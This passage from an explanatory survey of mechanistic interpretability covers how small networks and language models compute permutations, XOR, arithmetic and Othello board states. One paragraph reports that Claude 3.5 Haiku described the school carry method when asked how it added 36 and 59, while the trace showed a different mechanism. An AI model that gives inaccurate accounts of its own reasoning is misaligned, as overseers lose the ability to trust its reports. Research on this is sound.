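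Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations explained most of their main S5 network's behaviour. One was the sign, which is 1 for permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number. The other was the "standard" representation, which uses 4×4 matrices. The traces of the two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits, and the representations accounted for nearly all of the input embeddings. Replacing the relevant hidden activations with exact matrix entries cut the loss by 70 per cent. Removing the directions that carried the standard representation's product matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 from guessing evenly among the 120 answers.

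The explanation was weakest on the multiplication itself. In the neurons for the standard representation, the product matrix explained only 11 per cent of the variance, while the separate input matrices explained 77 per cent. Chughtai and colleagues thought the rest was a by-product of multiplying with such simple neurons, but they worked out the details only for the sign representation.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same design 128 times on S5 and 100 times on the permutations of six objects. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence of matrix multiplication. They noticed that each permutation's contribution to a neuron took only a few distinct values, and that the permutations sharing a value formed a coset. With three cards, the permutations that don't move the card in place 3 form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the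 full one. Applying the same further permutation after each of them gives a coset, which here contains every permutation that sends the card in place 3 to one particular place.

Suppose a neuron helps to decide whether the card that starts in place 3 ends up in place 1. The first shuffle moves this card to place p, and the second moves the card in place q to place 1, so the card ends up in place 1 exactly when p equals q. The network can therefore give the three places the values 2, 0 and −2 and subtract the value of p from the value of q. The neuron outputs zero when the result is negative, but a second neuron with the signs reversed then gives a positive output, so both are zero only when p equals q. The subtracting dice network detected doubles in the same way. Nine such tests identify any permutation of three cards, and 25 identify any permutation of five.

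The evidence for cosets was also strong. For over 99.2 per cent of the neurons, sorting permutations into the cosets of some subgroup reduced the variation in the neuron's input, usually to almost nothing. Removing the neurons that didn't fit changed accuracy in only two of the 128 S5 networks, where it fell to 99 and 98 per cent.

Stander and colleagues also argued that cosets explain why the logits had looked like traces. Suppose each candidate gets one vote for every card it puts in the right place. With three cards, the right answer gets three votes, a candidate one swap away from it gets one, and a candidate with every card in the wrong place gets none. Subtracting one from each total gives 2, 0 and −1, which are the traces from the triangle. Stander and colleagues proved that the number of shared cosets also correlates with the traces in larger groups. Researchers therefore could not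 tell from the logits which method had produced them.

### Why the causal tests did not settle it

The observations fitted both accounts, so Stander and colleagues intervened on the networks. Exchanging the two embeddings reduced mean accuracy to 1 per cent. Reversing the sign of one embedding reduced it to zero, but reversing both left it at 100 per cent, as the coset account predicts for neurons that check whether two values cancel. Replacing each neuron's cut-off with an absolute value kept accuracy perfect and lowered the loss. Stander and colleagues found this last result especially informative because the matrix account gives no reason to expect it.

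Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, and got results in the same direction. They concluded that such tests can be strong evidence against an explanation but only weaker evidence for it. Many of the predictions were not specific enough. For example, swapping the embeddings should ruin any network that encodes its two inputs differently, whatever it does with them afterwards. Chughtai and colleagues' ablation had the same limitation, because the directions they removed also carry the information about which card went where.

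In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a part's causal relevance, which both teams had established, from its causal role, the operation it performs. They argue that to establish a role, researchers have to state the operation in advance and find an intervention for which rival accounts predict different results.

Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. The triangle's matrices move the whole plane, but they always send corners to corners. Measured along a line parallel to one side, the corners can have positions 2, 0 and −2, the values in the card example. So the neurons do use a representation, but they apply it to a small set of points that it permutes, which is why their inputs are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set. For the standard representation of S5, it is five evenly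 spaced points in four dimensions.

This account also describes how the neurons work together. Each pair of points has a neuron and determines its output weights, and all the neurons in a group measure along the same line. The coset account had left the output weights and the exact values largely open. The new account also explains why the networks in Chughtai and colleagues' data learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The other representation needs at least ten points instead of five, so it needs at least 100 neurons instead of 25.

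To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without running it on every input (see the section on formal proofs). They trained 100 networks on S5, all of which were right on practically every input. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0 per cent for every network. The ρ-set explanation gave an average of 50.4 per cent, because the guarantee was close to 100 per cent for about half of the networks and 0 for the rest. Inspection showed that the ρ-set explanation didn't hold in 45 networks, either because the neurons measured along different lines or because some pairs were missing. For the other 55, the guarantee averaged 91.7 per cent.

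Wu and colleagues admit that a guarantee of zero doesn't refute the coset account, because they may have translated the account into a program too pessimistically. All 100 networks showed both the coset pattern and the representation pattern. Each of the earlier teams had correctly described a property of the neurons but mistaken it for the whole algorithm.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

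The permutation dispute ended with a fuller account that included both rivals, but other disputes may not end that way. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations pass the field's usual tests when a network is small enough to try them all. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They considered only explanations that were combinations of logic gates such as AND and OR.

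They searched in two ways, with a different meaning of "fits" in each:

- Where, then what: A circuit fits if it gives the right answer on every input with the rest of the network removed. An interpretation of that circuit fits if each neuron's activations separate cleanly into 0 and 1 in agreement with a logic gate. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.
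- What, then where: An algorithm fits if some groups of neurons match its intermediate variables, so that copying their activations from another input always has the same effect as copying the variables' values. They tried two algorithms for XOR. Both fitted, and there were 159 ways of placing them in the network.

The totals overstate the number of different explanations, because a circuit with a spare neuron added counts as a new circuit, and the same algorithm in another place counts again. But the two algorithms are different, and enlarging the network made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger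 network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that fitted.

A blog post about this work, *Paper Spotlight*, gives an example that can be checked by hand. Its XOR network has three hidden neurons. h₁ copies the first input, h₂ copies the second, and h₃ is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The output is 1 if

h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ > 1/2.

A student called Alice groups the terms as (h₁ − h₃) + (h₂ − h₃). She reads the two brackets as "only the first input is on" and "only the second is on", and the output as an OR of the two. Her colleague Bob rewrites the same condition as

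(1 − h₃) + (h₁ + h₂ − h₃) > 3/2.

He reads his brackets as "not both" and "at least one", and the output as an AND.

Patching can't distinguish their explanations. Alice can copy "only the first" from one input and "only the second" from another, so that both are 1, which never happens in a normal run. The output is then 1, as OR predicts. Bob can make both of his variables 0, which also never happens in a normal run, and the output is 0, as AND predicts. They disagree because they insist on describing the network with logic gates. If they said instead that it computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold, they would agree.

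### Causal abstraction and unrestricted mappings

The swapping tests belong to a general theory. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a mapping between their states under which interventions on the network match interventions on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a condition that can be written as

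τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i).

τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. For the subtracting dice network, τ computes the difference between the dice as U − V. If we copy U from a run on 6–1 into a run on 6–4, ω translates this into setting the difference to 5.

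Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers allow the mapping to change coordinates first. Most allow only linear changes, such as rotating the space of activations. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that takes two pairs of objects and determines whether both pairs have the same relation, where the objects in a pair are either "same" or "different". No grouping of its neurons matched the expected algorithm, but a match appeared after a rotation.

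But the definition doesn't require the mapping to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible mapping is allowed, every network matches every algorithm for its task under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. The activations then identify the input, so a complicated enough mapping can itself compute whatever variable the algorithm needs from them. The result doesn't apply to the table network for dice, because its activations for 6–1 and 6–5 are identical.

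Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated the problem in experiments on language models with random weights. The task was to identify the indirect object of a sentence. The untrained models couldn't do it, yet flexible mappings matched them to an algorithm for the task with 100 per cent accuracy under interventions. The models had learned no algorithm, so the structure must have come from the mappings.

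Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, as some small networks do, but if they allow any mapping at all, a match means nothing. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. One of their results suggests that complexity is still informative, because simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match as training progressed.

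Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. In their view, a network implements an algorithm whenever a suitable mapping exists, even a contrived one, because the mapping still specifies how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. They compare the result to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that loose definitions of computation let almost any physical system count as running almost any program. But they deny that every implemented algorithm is a good explanation. People want to use an explanation to predict what a system will do on untried inputs or after further training.

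Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child really compares relations, the same algorithm should work when arrows replace the faces. A mapping fitted only to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this, unless it uses variables that the system would also apply to arrows. This is the condition of reach from the ideal-algorithm view, and it makes a dispute about definitions testable. It should rule out most contrived mappings, but it can't decide between Alice and Bob, because their accounts make the same predictions for every input and for the interventions that either would propose.

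### What remains of the one true algorithm

Even the choice of coordinates can change what a network appears to compute. In terms of XOR's two inputs, the effect of switching one on depends on the other, so no sum of separate effects describes the output. In terms of Alice's two signals, the output is simply their sum. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, treats this choice as an experimental hypothesis and writes a set of interventions as

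y = Ax + w,

where y contains the measured changes in output, A records which components each intervention altered, x contains the effects to be estimated, and w is whatever the linear prediction misses. A bad choice of coordinates adds to w. Tests on networks built with Tracr, a tool that compiles known programs into transformer weights, showed that the kind of measurement an analysis needs depends on the coordinates.

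Erramilli addresses this problem by testing each description on interventions not used to fit it, and by adding interactions between components only if the remaining error requires them. In an experiment on when the language model Qwen-2.5-7B refuses requests, a sum of separate effects predicted the results of new interventions with an R² of 0.983, and adding interactions between pairs of components did not detectably improve the predictions. The procedure can show that a description is inadequate, but when two sets of coordinates predict equally well, it gives no reason to think the network uses one rather than the other.

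Hu and colleagues similarly advise researchers to treat the unit of explanation, whether a neuron, a circuit or a geometric shape, as a hypothesis, and to look for what stays the same across networks. Chughtai and colleagues had trained 50 networks on S5 and found that the choice of representations varied between random starts. The coset and representation patterns were more stable, but the complete ρ-set algorithm appeared in only about half of Wu and colleagues' networks, so the networks do not reliably share a full algorithm.

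The strict claim that every trained network contains exactly one true algorithm is therefore false. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics start from different quantities but make the same predictions. A weaker claim holds once researchers have fixed a vocabulary and a limited class of mappings. The weights then rule out most algorithms, and experiments can show which ones, such as subtraction for the table network and the Clock for the Pizza networks.

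On the ideal-algorithm view, the length of an explanation therefore has to include the mapping as well as the algorithm. A two-line program isn't a brief explanation of a network if the mapping that connects it to the activations is as complicated as the network. Counting both would exclude the matches with random networks, but it would leave Alice and Bob tied. It also wouldn't provide an explanation for networks that don't have one yet, such as the 45 permutation networks that did not fit Wu and colleagues' explanation.

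## Arithmetic in language models

The networks that add numbers or combine permutations each learn only one task. A language model learns arithmetic incidentally, from sums in ordinary text, and it could end up with several partial methods. Between 2024 and 2026, four teams examined language models doing sums and described what they found as a bag of heuristics, a helix, two parallel paths and a calculator made of circles.

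### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models use a general procedure, like the column subtraction taught to children, or recall answers from their training data. They studied GPT-J (released in 2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023), and Llama 3 8B and 70B (2024). The prompts were bare problems such as "226 - 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operations. Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number below 1,000, so it receives 226 as one item and has to produce the whole answer in one step. The 8B model correctly answered 97 per cent of additions, 96 per cent of subtractions, 84 per cent of multiplications and 92 per cent of whole-number divisions.

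Nikankin and colleagues patched one attention head or MLP block at a time to find the circuit, replacing its output with the one it gave on a prompt with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =". In Llama 3 8B, the first MLP block adds information about each number, for instance that it is above 100 or ends in 8. A few attention heads then copy the numbers and the operator to the final position. Six heads were enough for every operation except multiplication, which needed 20. The MLP blocks in the second half of the model then produce the answer at that position, and a probe could read the answer reliably only from that half of the model. When all other components were held at their average activations, the circuit kept 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by the right answer's logit.

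Within those later MLP blocks, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) were enough for correct answers. That makes 3,200 neurons per operation, and roughly 45 per cent of them were important for that operation only. Plots of each neuron's activation against the two numbers showed recognisable patterns, which Nikankin and colleagues sorted into five types of heuristic:

- Range: one of the numbers, or the result, lies in an interval such as 150 to 180.
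- Modulo: one of the numbers, or the result, leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5.
- Digit pattern: certain digits are in certain places, such as a 1 in the hundreds and a 2 in the units.
- Identical numbers: both numbers are the same. In subtraction, such neurons can favour the answer 0.
- Several results: the neuron favours two to four unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7. This type occurs only in division.

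A neuron counted as an example of a heuristic if the rule fitted at least 60 per cent of the prompts that most strongly activated the neuron. By this standard, 91 per cent of the important neurons matched at least one rule. The researchers drew up the types of heuristic after looking at the neurons, which makes the 91 per cent figure less impressive. They acknowledge that their sense of what counts as a pattern shaped the list.

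### How the heuristics produce 158

Each neuron pushes the logits of the candidate answers up or down, and the pushes add up. Approximately,

logit(c) = sum over neurons n of aₙ · vₙ(c),

where aₙ is the activation of neuron n on this prompt and vₙ(c) is how strongly its output weights favour the candidate c. Some neurons respond to only one of the numbers, for instance because 226 is even, and mostly supply information to later layers. Others respond to the two numbers together and favour the answers that fit. On "226 - 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it favours the numbers in that interval.

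That neuron can't separate 158 from the 30 other numbers in the interval. Suppose two more heuristics apply, one for results that end in 8 and one for results with a 5 in the tens place. With invented strengths of 2, 2 and 1, the votes come out like this:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | 5 in the tens place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 168 or 178 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
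| 157 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 148 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The correct answer gets the highest logit even though no single rule identifies it. If the logit for 158 is 1 higher than the logit for 168, the model gives 158 about 2.7 times the probability of 168, because probabilities grow exponentially with logits.

A wrong answer can arise when a neuron stays inactive even though its rule applies. If the tens-place neuron stays inactive, 158, 168 and 178 tie at 4, and a small contribution from any other source decides between them. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristics applied to the prompts it got wrong, so a shortage of applicable heuristics did not cause the failures. But the heuristic neurons gave the right answer less total support on those prompts. The difference was slight, so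 it explains little about why any particular sum fails.

### Ablation and training history

Nikankin and colleagues tested the heuristics by setting the activations of their neurons to zero. Removing all the neurons of one heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the heuristic applied, and by less on other prompts. In a second test, they chose the neurons separately for each prompt. Accuracy fell much more when they removed neurons whose heuristics applied to the prompt than when they removed the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not. The labels therefore predict which neurons matter for which prompt, which the original patching had not shown.

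Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether a model might have learned a proper algorithm early in training and replaced it later. They examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The heuristic neurons found in the final model took on their roles gradually. On average, those already in place accounted for 79 per cent of what all the heuristics contributed at each stage. Removing the 25 neurons per layer that best fitted a prompt brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. They conclude that the heuristics were the main mechanism throughout.

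This evidence against a separate algorithm has weaknesses. The record starts at the earliest version that was good at arithmetic, so it does not show how the skill began. Even the finished model got only 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions right on numbers up to 300. Ablation shows that the neurons are necessary, but they would also be necessary if they carried out the steps of an algorithm.

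The account also does not explain how the model works out the part of the answer that a heuristic neuron depends on. If a neuron is active for 226 − 68 because the answer, 158, ends in 8, something must already have computed that last digit.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B (2024) on additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, and looked at GPT-J most closely. Its activations change steadily along one direction as the number grows, and they also repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, since people count in tens, and modelled the activations for a number a as

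helix(a) = C · [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where the matrix C turns these nine values into activations.

A number's place on each circle is its remainder after division by the circle's period, T. For T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, the number 36 has the remainders 0, 1, 6 and 36, and 59 has 1, 4, 9 and 59. Adding each pair and taking remainders again gives 1, 0, 5 and 95, the positions of the sum, 95. This is the Clock algorithm with periods that suit decimal numbers.

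Patching experiments by Kantamneni and Tegmark support the helix. They changed the first number in a sum, then patched in the helix fitted for the original number. This raised the original answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the original number's real activations and 3.1 for a polynomial fit. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no causal effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it can fit any data. A helix for a + b also reproduced much of what the model relied on at the final position. Further patching suggested that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the final position, the MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks convert it into logits.

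Kantamneni and Tegmark tried adding numbers as lengths along a line, which seems simpler than using circles. The line fitted GPT-J's number representations almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80 per cent right. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that a tiny error changes the answer, whereas they are far apart on the smaller circles.

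Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. They found weaker evidence for the a + b helix in Llama 3.1 8B, which they think uses additional methods. Even in GPT-J, the helix did worse than a generic nine-number summary of the activations when the task was whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 or a simple equation.

When GPT-J gave a wrong number, the answer was exactly 10 too low in 46 per cent of cases and exactly 10 too high in 28 per cent. Its logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 away from the right answer also get high logits. A failure to carry does not seem to be the cause, because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the units digits added up to more than 10. "Addition plus noise" is therefore a poor description of GPT-J. The invented votes for 158 also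 left 168 among the closest alternatives, so this kind of error is not evidence for the helix over the heuristics.

### Two paths for 36 + 59

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) summarises research by the company Anthropic into how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) adds 36 and 59. The researchers trained a second network to replace the model's MLP blocks with more interpretable features, and mapped how these features influenced one another. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other determines its last digit using features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one where numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5.

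Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they do, even when the estimate is rough. If the estimate is about 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95, because 85 and 105 are further away. The estimate could be off by four in either direction without changing the result.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. The trace did not show this procedure. A model can learn to describe arithmetic from explanations people have written, while it develops its method of adding separately, through training to predict the answer. So the model's own description is poor evidence of how it calculates, even when the answer is right. The trace has limits too, because the stand-in network only approximates the original.

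### A calculator for months

Language models represent the months on a circle, so they might answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" by rotating around it, adding modulo 12. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. They also studied questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary additions of numbers from 1 to 100.

Researchers looked for directions in activation space whose contents they could swap between prompts with predictable results, using only linear mappings. Up to the MLP block in layer 18, they could change the starting month and the number of months to add separately. After that block, they could change the result but could no longer cleanly change the inputs. A circle of months for the result was not recognisable at the final position until layers 22 to 25, so the model had evidently combined the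 inputs without it.

When Feucht and colleagues copied the model's result for "6+8=" into a question about months, it tended to answer February, the month that corresponds to 14. When they copied its result for "six months after August" into an addition, it output 14 or 114. Over 60 per cent of these copies gave the expected sum, counting answers that were 100 too high. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but copying their results into additions produced different numbers. The model therefore treats August as 8, adds 6, and then converts 14 to February.

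This account also shows where some of the errors occur. When the model got a question about months wrong, such as twenty months after October, the swap still revealed the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases, so in those cases the addition had worked but the conversion had failed.

Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons, 0.2 per cent of the MLP block in layer 18. They fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 6 + 8, as Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains, the model adds remainders separately on each circle:

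- period 2: 0 + 0 = 0
- period 5: 1 + 3 = 4
- period 10: 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 4

The larger circles distinguish 14 from 4 and 24. Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Setting all the other neurons in the block to zero instead left accuracy at 86 per cent. Removing only the two neurons with period 2 moved some of the probability to neighbouring answers, which are odd when the right answer is even.

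These neurons may help explain the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. In Llama's MLP blocks, unlike GPT-J's, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums. On questions about months, weekdays or hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one sum that depends on the starting point and another that depends on the amount to add. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the multiplication combines the two inputs. The Clock algorithm needs such products. The difference between the two models' MLP blocks might also explain why Llama fitted the helix account less well.

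This account is incomplete. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size before moving points around them changed the model's answer, so the model probably also uses other information. The 28 neurons fail mostly when both numbers are large, which suggests that the set is missing some neurons with long periods. The study also does not explain how the model converts 14 to February.

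### Symbols, code and word problems

Models often solve a sum in one form but fail when it comes in another, and part of their method does change with the form. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) reports that Mamidanna and colleagues had identified a small set of attention connections that carry the numbers to the final position in direct arithmetic, but that this set was not enough for word problems or code.

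Naganna and colleagues looked at the later stage, where the neurons produce the answer. They gave Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models from 2024 the same kinds of sums written as symbols, Python code and word problems, and ranked the important neurons separately for each form. The three rankings overlapped most when limited to the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less when extended to more. The models thus seem to have a core of arithmetic neurons shared across the forms, along with others specific to one form. The shared neurons mostly followed the same types of heuristic in all three forms.

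When a model solved a sum in one form but not in another, Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the forms share a circuit and that failures come from differences in its activations. But the copied activations already contain information about the right answer, so the test shows that the last layers can use that information whatever the form of the problem, but not how the model would have obtained it. Together, the two findings suggest that the form of a problem mainly changes how the numbers reach the calculation and has less effect on the calculation itself.

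### Whether the accounts conflict

The studies differ in more than their explanations:

| Explanation | Main model and year of release | Sums |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics in single neurons | Llama 3 8B, 2024 | Four operations, numbers from 0 to 300 |
| Helix and Clock | GPT-J, 2021 | Addition, numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Rough size and last digit | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2024 | Addition, two-digit numbers |
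| Circles in layer 18 | Llama 3.1 8B, 2024 | Addition, numbers from 1 to 100, and months, weekdays and hours |

Even the two papers from 2026 study models from 2024, so none of these results shows how a model released in 2026 adds. The GPT-J, Pythia and Llama results also depend on numbers being single tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B, which splits numbers into digits, must need additional steps to combine the digits.

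The range of numbers matters even within one model. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of additions right on numbers up to 99 in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, but only 23 per cent on numbers up to 300 in Nikankin and colleagues' test. The prompts differed slightly, so the range may not account for the whole gap. GPT-J's number representations also jump at 100, which suggests that a helix fitted to smaller numbers does not continue unchanged past that point.

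Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different descriptions of the same thing. Claude's last-digit path resembles a circle of period 10, and its rough estimate resembles a range heuristic. The same neurons may even implement both the heuristics and the circles. Suppose a neuron's activation follows a wave of period 10 that peaks when the result ends in 8. The prompts that activate it most are exactly those whose results end in 8, so Nikankin and colleagues' procedure would give it a perfect score as an "ends in 8" heuristic. But the wave is still at 81 per cent of its peak height for results that end in 7 or 9. The heuristic description leaves out this part of the response, which the Clock account relies on because overlapping waves from several neurons combine to mark a point on the circle. Feucht and colleagues observed this kind of coordination in layer 18.

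Part of the disagreement between the circle and heuristic accounts is real. One of Nikankin and colleagues' subtraction neurons, in layer 29 of Llama 3 8B, most strongly favours 192, 384, 288 and 576, and they classify it as a heuristic for results divisible by 8. The circle accounts don't obviously explain this neuron, because none of the proposed circles has a period of 8. But "without algorithms" is too strong a description of addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers can move the sum that model computes from one task to another with the expected effect, as the correspondence condition requires. The evidence best supports the view that a Clock-like procedure explains much of how the models add small numbers, and that heuristics explain more of how they handle larger numbers and other operations.

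An experiment on a single model could test this reading. Researchers would fit each neuron that is important for addition and subtraction up to 300 in Llama 3.1 8B twice on the same pairs of numbers, once with an on/off rule and once with a sum of waves, using the same number of adjustable values. They would then replace the neurons' activations with each set of fits and compare the model's accuracy on new pairs. If the waves did much better, the neurons would be parts of a coordinated calculation. If the rules did as well, it would be reasonable to call the neurons heuristics. If the waves did better only for small additions, each account would be right about part of the model. Kantamneni and Tegmark have tested the wave fits in GPT-J, where they kept about 75 per cent of the performance that the neurons' real values gave.

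## Othello and chess networks

A language model can add 36 and 59 using only those two numbers, but a model that predicts moves in a board game has to work out the current position from all the earlier moves, because the position determines which moves are legal. Othello has simple rules, so researchers can calculate the true position after every move, look for it in a network's activations and study how the network computes it.

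### A model that saw only lists of moves

In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on a board with rows A to H and columns 1 to 8, so B4 is directly below A4. A move is legal only if it traps a straight or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4, and black can open with C5, D6, E3 or F4. For example, C5 traps the white disc on D5 between the new disc and the black one on E5.

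In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was a token, such as C5, and the model was trained only to predict legal next moves. It received no board, colours or rules. On new games its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any game that opened with C5, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent on games it had never seen.

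Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong in every layer, while probes with a hidden layer of their own got only 1.7 per cent wrong in the best layer. A flexible probe might work out the board by itself, a danger that Sutter and colleagues later proved for unrestricted mappings. But the same kind of probe got more than 25 per cent of squares wrong on an untrained network, so training must have put most of the information into the activations in usable form.

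The linear probes had failed because they were trained to identify a disc's colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). If a direction in activation space has the value 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", a black disc that stays in place produces 1, −1, 1, −1 as the turns alternate. To recover "black", a probe would have to compute the XOR of this value and whose turn it is, which no linear probe can do. Linear probes trained to identify "mine", "theirs" or "empty" reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 75 per cent for the colours.

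The choice makes sense for the task because the same rules apply to both players. Other architectures seem to learn the board too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello. They found that the models learned similar board features, and that matching these features to the board without supervision was up to 99 per cent accurate.

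### Changing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the board represented in its activations by editing that board. They adjusted the activations for the latest move until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because a single edit left old information that those layers could use. They then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the edited board.

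In the opening position, for example, if D5 were changed to black, black's legal moves would be E3, F3 and F4. A network unaffected by the edit might still rank C5, D6 and E3 highest. Its top three would then include two illegal moves and omit two legal ones, which would be scored as four errors.

In Li and colleagues' tests, the original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the edited boards, and the edits reduced this to 0.12. The edits worked just as well on positions that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the direction for "mine" or "theirs" to the activations, which cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Making an occupied square "empty" cut them from 2.73 to 0.02.

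These results are good evidence that the network represents the board in a form that later layers use. They meet the condition of correspondence, and the results on impossible positions show that the representation has some reach beyond the training data. Researchers often call such a representation a world model, though tests of behaviour alone can give a different impression (see the section on street maps and planetary orbits).

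### A local rule for flipping discs

We can find the board in the activations without knowing how the network computes it. An ordinary program would replay the game. After each move, it would check all eight directions from the new disc and flip any trapped line of opposing discs, using the same instructions everywhere on the board.

Finding the empty squares requires much less computation than working out who owns each disc, because a square stays occupied once someone has played on it. The first layer's attention heads collect the moves already played, and immediately after them a probe can distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report posted on a forum in 2024, proposes that the network works out who owns each disc by combining many rules, each limited to a small part of the board.

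The researchers traced one rule to a neuron in the network's second layer. If A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". A neuron in the previous layer suppresses this one if B4 is empty. The rule applies only to the fourth column.

The rule makes sense because a player often chooses A4 in order to trap discs further down the column. Suppose black has just played A4. White moves next, so "theirs" means black. The table gives three possible positions, with the colour of each disc before and after the move:

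| Square | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B4 | white, then black | white, then black | white throughout |
| C4 | white, then black | black throughout | white throughout |
| D4 | black throughout | white throughout | white throughout |
| Squares the rule gets right | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In position 1, the new disc traps B4 and C4 against D4, and the rule is right about all three squares. In position 2, it traps only B4, so the rule is wrong about D4. In position 3, E4 is also white and F4 is empty, so no black disc closes the line. The move is still legal if B5 is white and C6 is black, because it then traps B5 on the diagonal. The discs in the column don't change, but the neuron shifts the representation of all three squares in the wrong direction.

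The network usually recovers from such mistakes. According to the researchers, when the rule misfires, the network takes more layers to settle the states of B4 and C4, but later layers correct the errors. The probes show the represented state of many squares swinging back and forth through the early layers, as expected if fallible rules were adding up and cancelling. The 0.01 per cent of illegal predictions may come from rare positions in which the corrections fail, but the researchers had not tested this. They also could not rule out a single compact algorithm running alongside the rules. One well-understood rule and these fluctuations make their account plausible but don't establish it for the whole board.

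### Whether many local checks can be an algorithm

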